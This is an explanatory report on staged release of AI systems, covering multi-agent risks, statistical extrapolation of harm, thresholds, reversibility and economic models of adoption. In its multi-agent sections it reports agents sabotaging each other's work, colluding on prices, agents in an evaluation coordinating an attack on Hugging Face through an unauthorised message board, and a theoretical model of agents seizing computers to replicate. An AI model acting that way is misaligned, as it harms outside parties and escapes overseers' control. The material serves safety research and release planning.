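People who rely on the same model can all make the same mistake at the same time. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents built on one model started work on a game together, and 18 of them gave their separate copies of the code the same name. That did little damage, but shared errors can matter a great deal in a market. Suppose 1,000 firms use the same model to decide when to sell shares, and each firm sells by mistake on 1% of days. If the errors are independent, about ten firms sell by mistake each day, but if they coincide, all 1,000 sell on one day in 100. Each firm's error rate is the same in both cases, and a trial with ten firms would probably not move the price even if all ten sold by mistake at once. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026)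 therefore treats a group of agents that share a model as a separate risk from any single agent.

Agents can also cause harm by reacting to one another. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about the others. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. The newest model tested, Mythos 5, reached a truce in 98% of runs, but in most runs with two older models, the conflict ended by force or did not end. In another experiment, between three and eight agents sold the same product. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and they matched each other's prices to the penny even without one. A shop that tried such an agent while its competitors set prices by hand would not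 discover how the agents behave together.

Overload is a third way for harm to grow faster than use. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a real case in which programs collecting AI training data sent so many requests to small code-hosting websites that some went down. Anthropic saw something similar when it asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

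Growth in use can also overwhelm people who review work. Suppose the volunteers who maintain a program can check 100 bug reports a week, and every 100 users of an AI tool send one report a week. With 9,000 users, 90 reports arrive each week and the volunteers keep up. With 12,000 users, an expansion ratio of only 1.33, 120 reports arrive and the backlog grows by 20 a week. After a year, a new report waits more than ten weeks. Courts and scientific reviewers could face the same problem if AI makes it easier to submit claims and papers than to check them.

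Finally, a larger system is a more attractive target for attackers. If an attack costs $50,000 to develop and earns $1 for each user it reaches, it loses money against a system with 10,000 users and makes a profit against one with 100,000. There might then be no attacks during the early stage. This argument is based on attackers' incentives rather than measured attack rates, but a simulation shows how the number of attackers and the size of the system can interact.

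In *WolfSociety*, Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which agents exchanged messages and traded for 30 days. The harmful agents tried to talk up a share price and then sell. The researchers counted a run as a collapse if the manipulation spread widely and severely disrupted prices or trading. Half the runs collapsed when 4.7% of agents were harmful in a market of 100, and when 2.2% were harmful in a market of 2,000. If 3% of agents were harmful, the smaller market would usually survive and the larger one would usually collapse.

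However, collapsing the larger market took more attackers in total, about 44 instead of 5. A fixed number of attackers did less damage as the market grew. Growth therefore made the market more fragile only if the number of attackers also rose enough, in this case about ninefold for a market 20 times the size. The researchers chose the cut-offs for a collapse, so these percentages describe the simulation and not any real market.

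### Why comparing users with non-users misses the harm

A canary release compares users with non-users. If U(x) is the average outcome for users when a share x of people have the system, and V(x) is the average for non-users, the comparison gives

U(x) − V(x)

The developer wants to know how life with the system everywhere differs from life without it, which is

U(1) − V(0)

The difference in outcomes between users and non-users equals the release's effect on users if nobody's outcome depends on anyone else's access, but the two can differ widely otherwise. Suppose bug reports took two days to check before the release, and take five days once 10% of programmers have the AI tool. Users and non-users wait in the same queue, so the difference between them is 5 − 5 = 0, although everyone now waits three days longer. A harm budget calculated from that difference would include no harm from the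 delay and would allow a larger next step.

Comparing people who have a system with people who don't can also exaggerate its benefit. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a LinkedIn feature that improved the information advertisers use to choose whom to reach. Members with the feature saw more adverts than members without it, but the difference shrank as LinkedIn gave the feature to more people. Advertisers' total budgets had barely grown, so the first members had probably received adverts that would otherwise have gone to others. An AI tool for writing job applications could show the same pattern. Its first users might get more interviews, but if every applicant had it, there would be no more jobs than before and recruiters would have more to read.

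### Testing for interference as access grows

The share of people with the system rises at each stage of a staged release, which provides data for testing whether one person's use affects others. Without such interference, the gap in outcomes between users and non-users should stay about the same. Han and colleagues developed a test for whether the gap changes by more than chance would explain.

In the simplest version, the developer takes everyone who had the system at both of two stages and matches each person with somebody who had it at neither. It calculates the average gap at each stage and the change between them. Then, for each pair, a computer decides at random whether to swap the results from the two stages, and calculates the change again. After B such shuffles,

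p-value = (1 + number of shuffles with at least as large a change) / (B + 1)

If only one of 199 shuffles produces as large a change as the real data, the p-value is 2/200, or 1%, which is fairly strong evidence of interference.

LinkedIn runs this test on experiments in its advertising market after the 25% stage. It then gives the most suspicious ones priority on a separate platform that splits the market in half. Teams had been waiting weeks for a turn on that platform.

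The test has two weaknesses for safety. It assumes that the effects of one stage don't carry over into the next, so users getting better at using an AI system could trigger a false alarm. It can also miss a harm that affects everyone equally. In the bug-report example, the gap is zero at both 10% and 25% of users, however long the queue has become. A more general version of the test compares people with many affected contacts to people with few, so it could detect a harm that spreads among friends, but not one that affects everyone equally.

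### Extrapolating from the stages to everyone

Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu (2022), in *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge*, estimate the outcome of giving everyone the system without needing to know who affects whom. At each stage, they average the outcome over the whole population instead of comparing people who have the system with people who don't. They then draw a curve through the averages and extend it to the point where everyone has the system.

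The method requires the developer to assume a shape for the curve. If people's effects on one another add up, average harm rises in a straight line with the share of users. If harm also depends on pairs of people both having the system, as with the negotiating agents, the curve is quadratic. In general, a harm that depends on combinations of up to k people gives a curve of degree k. The researchers' example is a chat room for up to five people, which gives a curve of degree 5. A curve of degree k has k + 1 unknown coefficients, so the developer needs measurements at k + 1 different shares of users, one of which can be zero.

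The estimate for full release is a weighted sum of those measurements. If the developer measured the shares x₀, x₁ … x_k, the weight on the measurement at x_t is the product, over every other share x_s, of

(1 − x_s) / (x_t − x_s)

The denominators are the distances between stages. When the stages are close together, the weights become very large and multiply any measurement error. The last column of the table assumes that every measurement has the same standard error and that the errors are independent.

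| Assumed curve | Shares measured | Weights | Error in the estimate, compared with one measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0, 10% | −9, 10 | 13 times |
| Quadratic | 0, 5%, 10% | 171, −360, 190 | 442 times |
| Quadratic | 0, 25%, 50% | 3, −8, 6 | 10 times |
| Cubic | 0, 17%, 33%, 50% | −10, 36, −45, 20 | 62 times |

Suppose a service normally receives 10 complaints a week per 1,000 people, and a new system adds 2x + 20x² when a share x of people have it. The true figures are 10.00 at the start, 10.15 at 5% and 10.40 at 10%. The weights correctly predict 32 complaints at full release:

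171 × 10.00 − 360 × 10.15 + 190 × 10.40 = 32

If the developer measures 10.25 at the 5% stage instead of 10.15, an error of 1%, the prediction becomes −4, which is impossible. With stages at 25% and 50%, the true figures are 11.75 and 16.00. The same error of 0.10 at the 25% stage lowers the prediction only from 32 to 31.2.

The developer would need about 1,800 times as much data to get equally precise predictions from the 5% and 10% stages. Small steps therefore limit the damage, but the developer learns little from them about harm at full scale. AI labs usually go straight from a few vetted partners to the public, which leaves them with no intermediate measurements.

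In simulations, the method's estimates were correct on average, while the ordinary comparison remained wrong no matter how many people took part. But the method requires users to be chosen at random at every stage. A developer that starts with careful partners would mistake the difference between partners and the public for an effect of scale. The method also assumes that nothing else affecting the outcome changes between stages. If complaints always rise in December, a release that reaches 50% of users in December will look worse than it is.

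The developer also has to guess the degree of the polynomial. Cortez and colleagues recommend guessing low when in doubt, because extra degrees magnify errors. But when harm accelerates, a low guess is dangerous because it can underestimate the harm at full release. If the true added harm is 20x³, where x is the fraction released, a quadratic curve fitted to the harm at 0, 25% and 50% release predicts 12.5 at full release instead of 20.

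### Giving a whole town or firm full access

A developer can observe full adoption without releasing the system to everyone by giving it to all the members of one self-contained group, such as a town, a company or a local market. The developer can then compare that group with similar groups that don't have the system. A town of 100,000 in a country of 10 million contains only 1% of the population, but a release there would show how a court is affected when every resident can generate legal claims. If the developer gave the system to a random 1% of the country, each court would receive hardly any extra claims.

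Han and colleagues suggest this kind of trial when their test detects interference. *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference* (2024) combines it with a gradual release. It finds that assigning connected people together can improve the estimate if the developer knows enough about their connections. A developer could also give different towns different levels of access, such as 25%, 50% and 100%, and measure the curve instead of extrapolating it.

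The group given access has to be one in which the harm would appear. People in one town can overload their own court, but they would add little to the work of volunteers who maintain a program used around the world. To test for that second harm, the developer should choose a few software projects and give the tool to everyone who contributes to them. Cortez and colleagues point out that many networks don't divide into separate groups, so some effects will spread beyond any group the developer chooses. These trials are also less precise than the number of people in them suggests. Ten towns provide only ten observations of how a town's court copes, even if a million people live in them.

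### Experiments with populations of agents

AI agents are easier to test in large groups than people are, because a developer can start thousands of copies at once. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) classified the risks of interacting AI systems and called them underappreciated and understudied. Researchers have since run several experiments in which group size changed the result.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which pairs of agents from a group repeatedly chose between two words and were rewarded for picking the same one. The whole group almost always settled on one word eventually. For one pair of words, agents based on Meta's Llama model individually preferred one word, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other. Larger groups were also more predictable. Beyond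 a certain size, every run that reached agreement ended with the same word, but that size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. To simulate the largest groups, the researchers used the models' recorded probabilities of choosing each word instead of running thousands of models.

Selfishness can also become more advantageous as a group grows. Willis and colleagues asked three commercial models to write strategies for games that set private gain against the common good. In one game, each player can keep a unit of money or contribute it to a pot, which the game doubles and divides equally among the n players. A contributor therefore gets back 2/n of each unit. Contributing costs a player half a unit in a group of four and 0.97 of a unit in a group of 64. When simulated users copied whichever strategies earned more, larger groups ended up mostly selfish and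 worse off overall. Four agents in a trial could therefore appear cooperative for reasons that would not apply to a group of 64.

Agents that behave well alone can also hold one another in a bad state. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly told each agent what the others thought about a two-sided question and asked for its own view. Across nine models and 100 questions, one formula described the answers well:

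chance of choosing the first option = ½ {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

Here m is the balance of opinion, from −1 when everyone favours the second option to 1 when everyone favours the first. The agent's own bias is h, and β measures how strongly it follows the majority. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent chooses the first option 69% of the time when the group is evenly divided, but 6% of the time when 95% of the group favours the second. The group can therefore stay on the second option even though its members would tend to choose the first if opinion were evenly divided.

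The effect of group size depends on the task and on how capable the agents are. In *CollabSim* (2026), agents' shared understanding fell as groups grew in one task and rose in another, though in the second what they shared was mostly distrust of each other. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a game, the share of code changes that made it into the finished program fell steeply for two older models as the group grew from 10 agents to 80, while newer models still got most of their changes accepted.

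A new model can also help at one stage of release and do harm at the next. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had between 7 and 15 small models compete for a limited resource, such as charging points for cars. More sophisticated agents overloaded the resource less often than simple ones when it could serve more than about half of them at once, but more often when it could serve fewer. With five charging points, sophisticated agents would therefore cause fewer overloads than simple ones among seven cars, but more among 14.

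These experiments use simple games, and most use identical agents. They are good evidence that results from a small group can be misleading about a larger one, but they are a poor guide to the group size at which any real system would fail.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, present a more alarming theoretical case. They imagine agents that gain unauthorised access to computers and use them to start more agents, while defenders shut others down. Let p(N) be the chance that N cooperating agents succeed in an attempt, κ the number of agents they then add per existing agent, and μ the share that defenders shut down in the same period. The population grows if κ × p(N) is greater than μ. If a developer has tested 16 agents, the model gives

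p(N) = 1 − [1 − p(16)] × (N/16)^(−β)

where β here measures how much the agents gain from cooperating. In the researchers' example, p(16) is 10%, β is 0.035, and the population needs a success rate of 20% to grow. It shrinks at 16 agents and starts to grow at about 463, although no individual agent has become more capable.

The threshold is very sensitive to β. Doubling β would lower the threshold to about 86 agents, and halving it would raise the threshold to about 13,400. These cases are hard to distinguish with small tests. With β at 0.035, going from 8 agents to 16 raises the success rate only from 7.8% to 10%, and by the rule of thumb for canary releases, detecting that difference would take about 2,700 attempts at each size.

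Crawley and Tanaka don't claim that any existing system is near such a threshold. But they point out that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, while it has published results on cybersecurity-related tasks only for groups of up to 16. The expansion ratio is about 625, though the tasks were different. They recommend "population pacing", in which a lab tests gradually larger groups in controlled environments, measures how ability grows with group size, and re-estimates the threshold for every new model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends testing the whole system in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and adds that failures among interacting agents often take time to emerge.

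The controlled environment has to contain the agents being tested. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that the attack lasted several days and that the agents organised it on an unauthorised shared message board.

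A test with many agents can therefore be a dangerous step even if no customer has access. It seems sensible to increase the number of agents in stages too, and to check at each stage that they can't reach outside systems or agents they aren't meant to reach. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that misbehaviour may be correlated across copies of a model, so if a few agents misbehave, a developer shouldn't count on most of the others to behave well.

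### Thresholds above the largest stage

No schedule can reveal a sharp threshold above the largest stage tried, because the harm doesn't appear below the threshold. The volunteers in the earlier example keep up with bug reports from 3,000, 6,000 and 9,000 users, so a curve fitted to those results predicts no trouble at 12,000. Waiting longer at 9,000 users wouldn't reveal the problem either. Cortez and colleagues note that their assumption of a low-degree curve generally rules out thresholds.

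A developer who knows which threshold to look for can sometimes find it by measuring something other than harm. The volunteers' waiting times look fine at 9,000 users, but the volunteers are already at 90% of capacity, which is a clear warning. Johnson makes a similar point about shared resources, since the ratio of capacity to agents is known before release. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which researchers predicted a tipping point from measurable features of a group of people. For AI agents, *Indirect tipping* (2026) studies how large a determined minority must be to overturn an established convention. As the simulated population grew from 100 to 10,000, that size approached the value that a mathematical model predicted.

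When the developer doesn't know where a threshold is, smaller steps limit how far a release can overshoot it. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a lab that starts with 16 agents and keeps doubling the population crosses the threshold of 463 when it reaches 512. Additions then exceed losses by about 1%, so the population grows slowly and the lab has some time to react. A lab that multiplies the population by ten at each step goes from 160 agents to 1,600, where additions exceed losses by about 17%.

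Going back below the threshold may not undo the harm. De Marzo and colleagues added agents with fixed opinions to groups of 50 and later removed them. On one question, 35 such agents changed the group's opinion, and the group kept the new opinion after they left. On another, the group returned to its original opinion after the agents left, even though the researchers had added 225.

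## Reversibility and the cost of waiting

A developer can take a larger step if it can undo that step afterwards. But switching a system off may not undo all of its effects. People who hold their own copies may still be able to use it. Some harm may last, as when an agent has already sent money to a fraudster. People may also keep what they learned from the system, such as a way into a bank's computers.

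### What a developer can take back

| Case | Access | Harm already done | What others have learned or copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update to a hosted chatbot | Easy to withdraw | Lasts if people acted on bad advice | Usually little |
| Agent with standing permissions | Easy to withdraw, if the developer also cancels what the agent set up | Backups can restore files, but nobody can unsend a message | Leaked data stays leaked |
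| Hosted model that can find security flaws | Easy to withdraw | Stolen data stays stolen | Users still know the flaws until somebody repairs them |
| Open weights | Impossible to withdraw | Depends on the harm, and may continue | Anyone can keep and modify a copy |

Developers can usually restore an earlier version of a chatbot quickly, and OpenAI brought back the earlier GPT-4o in about a day. But a rollback does not undo what users have already done on a flattering model's advice, such as quitting a job.

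An agent with standing permissions acts for its user without asking each time. Switching off the model prevents new decisions, but a payment the agent scheduled last week will still go out, and a password it created will still work. The developer needs a record of everything the agent has set up and a way to cancel each item. The developer can also make mistakes easier to repair, for example by holding payments for 24 hours or having the agent move files to a bin instead of deleting them.

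The developer of a hosted model that finds security flaws can close a user's account in seconds or take the model offline, as Anthropic did with two such models in June 2026. But a user who has found a flaw in a bank's software can still exploit it after losing access. For this kind of misuse, the developer should treat adding each new user as a largely irreversible step.

Withdrawal may also get harder as people come to depend on a system. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) suggest that once secondary schools use chatbots, it may be impossible to remove them, even if they clearly harm learning. But ten schools that tried a chatbot for a term could probably go back to their old lessons, so the size of a step can affect whether the developer can reverse it.

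### The Stable Diffusion leak

A stage can also become irreversible by accident. In August 2022, Stability AI was releasing Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, in stages. It first offered the model on its own servers and planned to publish the weights (the model's parameters) later. Solaiman reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

The first stage was less contained than hosted access alone would have been. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, more than 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million images a day, and approved researchers could also download the weights. 80 Level's *Developers of Stable Diffusion Release the AI's Code* reports that the developers restricted downloads to academic research to guard against misuse. Once researchers had copies, somebody could leak the model without breaking into a server.

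According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, users of the anonymous forum 4chan reportedly got hold of the model before its release and made pornographic fakes of celebrities. Deleting the leaked file from one website would not have removed the pictures or other copies of the file.

The database dates the leak to 17 August. Stability AI released the whole model to the public on 22 August (Willison, 2022, *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*), so the leak seems to have brought a planned step forward by only a few days. It would have mattered much more if the company had still been deciding whether to publish the weights at all.

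Meta lost control of its language model LLaMA in a similar way. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that a 4chan user posted a link to the entire package soon after the company began accepting developers' applications for access.

Each additional user who receives the weights raises the chance of a leak. If each recipient has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking them, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 5% with 50 recipients, 18% with 200, and 63% with 1,000. An expansion that looks modest can therefore carry a substantial risk of becoming a release to everyone. Keeping the weights on a server avoids this risk, though someone may still steal them and users may share their passwords. Solaiman considers restrictions on downloads unreliable but useful as a barrier.

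### Faster withdrawal allows larger steps

When a step goes wrong but the developer can still withdraw access, the harm grows until it notices the problem and removes the last user. If N people have the system, each person's use causes h harmful incidents a day on average, and T days pass before everybody loses access, then

harm ≈ N × h × T

As in the earlier error-budget example, halving the time therefore allows the developer to double the step.

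This rule treats T as fixed, but a problem often comes to light sooner when more people have the system. Suppose each incident takes L days to surface, the developer acts when it has received k reports, and withdrawal takes another W days. At N × h incidents a day, it takes k/(N × h) days to accumulate k incidents, so the total is

harm ≈ k + N × h × (L + W)

The k incidents that prompt a withdrawal happen whatever the size of the step. Suppose that every 100,000 users cause one incident a day, the developer acts on the fifth report, incidents take three days to surface and withdrawal takes one day. A release to 100,000 users then causes about 9 incidents in total and a release to a million causes about 45, so a step ten times as large does five times as much harm.

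The developer can shorten L by reading a sample of conversations instead of waiting for complaints, and can shorten W with automatic rollback. Cutting L + W from four days to two reduces the expected harm with a million users from 45 incidents to 25.

Faster withdrawal allows a larger release, but the increase is smaller when harm rises faster than use. For a harm that requires two users to meet, doubling the number of users quadruples the daily harm, so halving the time to withdrawal allows only about 1.4 times as many users for the same total harm. Noticing problems sooner does not allow a larger release of open weights, because the developer cannot end access to them.

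### Option value

In 1974, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and work by Claude Henry introduced what economists now call quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a system to everyone now or wait a month. The system would bring a benefit of 10 a month if it is safe and a net loss of 30 a month if it is harmful. The developer puts the chance of harm at 20%. A month of research will show which it is, whether or not anyone is using the system, and the developer considers only the next two months.

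Without further information, a month of release is worth 80% × 10 − 20% × 30 = 2 on average. A developer that knows by the second month whether the system is safe will release it only if it is, so that month is worth 80% × 10 = 8 on average.

| Situation | Release now | Wait a month |
|---|---|---|
| The developer can withdraw the system | 2 + 8 = 10 | 0 + 8 = 8 |
| The developer cannot withdraw it | 2 + 2 = 4 | 0 + 8 = 8 |
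| The developer cannot withdraw it, and the month teaches nothing | 2 + 2 = 4 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

The developer should release the system now and collect the first month's expected benefit if it can withdraw the system later, and should wait if it cannot. The benefits, losses and probabilities are the same in both cases, so the recommendation differs only because of whether the release can be undone.

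The quasi-option value in this example is 6, the difference between the value of waiting with research (8) and without it (2). *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) compares it to a tax on acting now that corrects the decision of someone who overlooks that more information is coming. That person would value releasing at 4 and waiting at 2, and so would release. Subtracting 6 from the value of releasing lowers it to −2, which makes waiting the better choice.

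Releasing now can be better than waiting even when the quasi-option value is positive. If the chance of harm is 10% instead of 20%, releasing now is worth 12 and waiting is worth 9, even if the release is irreversible. An irreversible release is better than waiting when the chance of harm is below about 14%, compared with 25% for a release that the developer can withdraw, so it requires stronger evidence of safety.

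The research also needs a fair chance of finding the harm. At the original 20%, if a month of research would reveal a harmful system with probability D, waiting is worth 2 + 6D, which exceeds 4 only when D is above one third.

### Where the economic models disagree

In the example, evidence arrives whether or not anyone uses the system. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning and contrast it with dependent learning, in which people find out only by going ahead. An oil company must drill a well to learn how much oil is there, but biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without cutting the forest down. Recent economic models of AI regulation reach different conclusions largely because they assume different kinds of learning.

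Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence comes with time. They imagine an economy whose sectors can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may bring a disaster. If the disaster comes, some sectors cannot switch back. In simplified form, a sector should adopt the new technology when

gain from using it now > μ × λ × η × loss from being unable to switch back

Here μ is the current belief that a disaster will come, λ is the rate at which it would arrive if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector gets stuck. If η is zero, the right side disappears and a sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it is more productive. If η is positive, sectors should adopt gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster as years pass without a disaster.

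In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the initial probability that the new technology will eventually cause a disaster is 20%. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology would then be unable to stop using it. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth justifies slower adoption here because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage, and because a short delay gives up little compared with very large future benefits.

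Those decades depend on the assumption that a harm would take 20 years to appear on average, so they are no guide to how long a release should take. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls from 20% to about 8%. If a harm would take 20 weeks to appear on average, μ would fall as far in 20 weeks. The model's general advice to start slowly and speed up is more useful. Drug trials instead take smaller steps as the dose approaches a dangerous level. Steps can grow in Acemoglu and Lensman's model because the danger either exists or doesn't, and time without a disaster makes it less likely to exist.

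Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that evidence comes only from use. Gans's model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first equals the share of full adoption, so release to 30% of users gives a 30% chance. If b is the benefit, d the damage from a harmful system, μ the chance of harm and δ the weight on the second period, full release of a reversible system is worthwhile when

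b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0

In the earlier example, b is 10, d is 40 (giving the net loss of 30) and δ is 1, so the developer should release whenever μ is below 40%. At 30%, it expects to lose 2 in the first month but gain 7 on average afterwards, because it keeps the system only if it proves safe. Without learning from use, the limit would be only 25%, so a reversible release has some value as an experiment.

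If the developer cannot reverse the release, Gans's result depends on how optimistic the developer is initially. The prospect of learning makes an optimist more cautious and can lead a pessimist to start releasing. In Gans's example, when the chance of harm is 20%, the best first step is to release to two-thirds of users, while a developer who expected to learn nothing would release to everyone. At 27%, the best first step is still about 45% of users, though a developer who expected to learn nothing would not release at all.

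A first step of two-thirds is large because Gans assumes that evidence grows in exact proportion to use, which is unrealistic for most harms. Releasing a system to 1% of 100 million users would reveal most common faults almost at once. If that 1% were certain to reveal the harm, starting with 1% would be worth 7.96 in the example at a 20% chance of harm, compared with 4.67 for Gans's two-thirds. Fisher and Hanemann had already written in 1985 that the right amount of development depends on how quickly the returns to further evidence diminish.

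Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, allow for such diminishing returns. In their model, a developer can first give an AI system to a limited group, which they call beta testing, and the chance that a test on n people produces any information is

(n/κ)^α

where κ is the number of people that guarantees a result, and a lower α means that small tests work better. They also assume that the developer can reverse the first stage without lasting effects, that it feels only its own share of the harm to outsiders, and that it is more optimistic about that harm than the rest of society.

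Developers then sometimes skip beta testing when it would be worthwhile. If uncertainty about harm to others is low, the developer and society both prefer immediate release. If it is moderate, the developer releases immediately, while society would prefer a test. If it is high, both want a test, but the developer's test includes too many people. When α is one half, the size of the test rises with the square of the ratio of its expected benefits to its costs. If that ratio is twice as high for the developer as for society, the developer would test on four times as many people as society would prefer.

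Taxing the expected harm doesn't solve the problem, because regulators cannot observe what developers believe, and a developer can lower its tax by pretending to be pessimistic. Guerreiro and colleagues instead propose that a regulator limit the number of people in the test and then approve or withdraw the system based on the results. This works only if the regulator can judge the harm reasonably well.

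| Model | How evidence arrives | Whether users can go back | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | With time, regardless of use | Some cannot | Adopt gradually, then faster |
| Gans | With use, in proportion to it | Considers both cases | Release faster if reversible; otherwise the answer depends on prior beliefs |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | With use, sometimes from a small test | Yes | Developers skip useful tests or make them too large |

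Each assumption fits some harms from AI. Expert testers can find out whether a model helps with a cyberattack before any customer has it, so time in the laboratory is productive. They are less likely to discover how millions of people will come to rely on a chatbot for personal advice. Gans similarly notes that laboratory results carry over poorly when people change their behaviour in response to a system. Sam Altman, quoted by Guerreiro and colleagues, has said of AI's risks that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". When a harm depends on how people behave, this argument strongly supports having a first stage but only weakly supports making it large.

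In *The right way to regulate AI*, a commentary in the Oman Observer, Gans recommends more small experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage, and efforts to make AI adoption easier to reverse. Gans doesn't treat the model as a case for releasing everything quickly.

### A law for releases that nobody can recall

European law already applies this reasoning to genetically modified organisms. A modified plant can reproduce and spread, so its developer may be unable to recall it. *Division of Powers between the EU and the Member States* describes the precautionary argument that authorities should control such organisms before dangerous and irreversible consequences occur, without waiting for certainty.

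The European Union set out a "step by step" principle in the preamble to Directive 2001/18/EC, which governs the deliberate release of genetically modified organisms. Developers should reduce containment and increase the scale of release gradually, taking each step only if an evaluation of the earlier ones shows that human health and the environment will remain protected. Before an organism goes on the market, its developer must also have field-tested it satisfactorily in ecosystems it could affect.

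The preamble sets a condition for taking the next step, though it doesn't specify an expansion ratio. A predetermined timetable would not meet that condition. The principle also treats containment and scale as separate variables, much as an AI developer can loosen a model's restrictions or admit more users.

Open weights are the closest match in AI. The developer can keep the model on its servers while it gathers evidence, but it loses control of the model once it publishes the weights. A clean record from the hosted stage is incomplete evidence that publishing is safe, because people who download the model can remove its filters and train it further. The equivalent of a field test is to have testers make these changes on machines the developer controls and see what the altered model can do.

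### The case for larger steps

Delay deprives users of benefits even when nothing goes wrong. In the earlier example of growth from 1,000 to 100 million users, tenfold steps took 20 weeks and doublings took 68. By week 68, the faster schedule would have provided about 4.8 billion user-weeks, compared with about 0.5 billion on the slower one. If the system is safe and worth $1 a week to each user, the slower schedule costs users about $4.3 billion. Developers and regulators can easily overlook this loss because incident reports don't cover delayed benefits.

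Staging can also be unfair, because somebody has to choose who goes first. Solaiman warns that when companies control access, they gain power over how others may use and study AI, and that these companies rarely employ the people most affected by it. An early user of a model that finds software flaws can repair its own systems while its competitors wait for access. For ordinary products, the developer can reduce this unfairness by choosing early users at random. Random selection is a poor way to decide who gets a dangerous ability, so some unfairness remains in those releases.

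A developer may also learn nothing from a slow step. Suppose that in the model by Guerreiro and colleagues κ is 10,000 people and α is one half. A test on 100 people then has only a 10% chance of producing information. In the option-value example, waiting was worthwhile only if it had more than a one-in-three chance of revealing the harm, which would require a test on at least 1,100 people with these values. Before choosing a small stage, a developer should be able to name a plausible result that would change its next decision. If it can't, it should enlarge the stage, improve the monitoring or skip the stage.

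Holding a system back can also leave defenders without tools that attackers have, once rivals catch up. Anthropic expected rivals to take 6 to 12 months to catch up with Claude Mythos.

### How much time defenders gain

The same forecast supports holding such a model back from the public in the meantime. A release gives attackers the ability now, when they might otherwise have to wait for rivals to provide it. If rivals are equally likely to catch up after 6 or 12 months, an immediate public release without safeguards gives up an average of 9 months of preparation. The release is also irreversible in that attackers keep what they find, even if the model is later withdrawn.

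The time helps only defenders who can use it. Suppose a developer starts by giving 50 organisations access and expands every eight weeks, and each organisation needs 13 weeks with the model to find and repair its most serious flaws. The table shows how many would have finished by the time rivals catch up.

| Expansion ratio | Ready if rivals catch up after 26 weeks | Ready if rivals catch up after 52 weeks |
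|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 800 |
| 4 | 200 | 12,800 |
| 10 | 500 | 500,000 |

If rivals need a year, the expansion ratio makes a very large difference. If they need only six months, even tenfold steps prepare just 500 organisations, and which organisations the developer chooses matters more than the ratio. In that case, the developer should start with those that maintain widely used software, because one repair can protect everyone who installs it.

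Larger release steps also help less while flaws are found faster than they are fixed. Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them, and many of its partners were already using Mythos Preview to write fixes.

Defenders don't always need the most dangerous model. Anthropic had released Claude Security, which uses the company's latest public models to scan code and suggest repairs, and it planned to give many more organisations Mythos-level abilities for specific defensive tasks. These options weaken the argument that a slow release leaves defenders with nothing. They also let a developer expand access quickly for defenders while delaying public access, if it can tell defenders from attackers.
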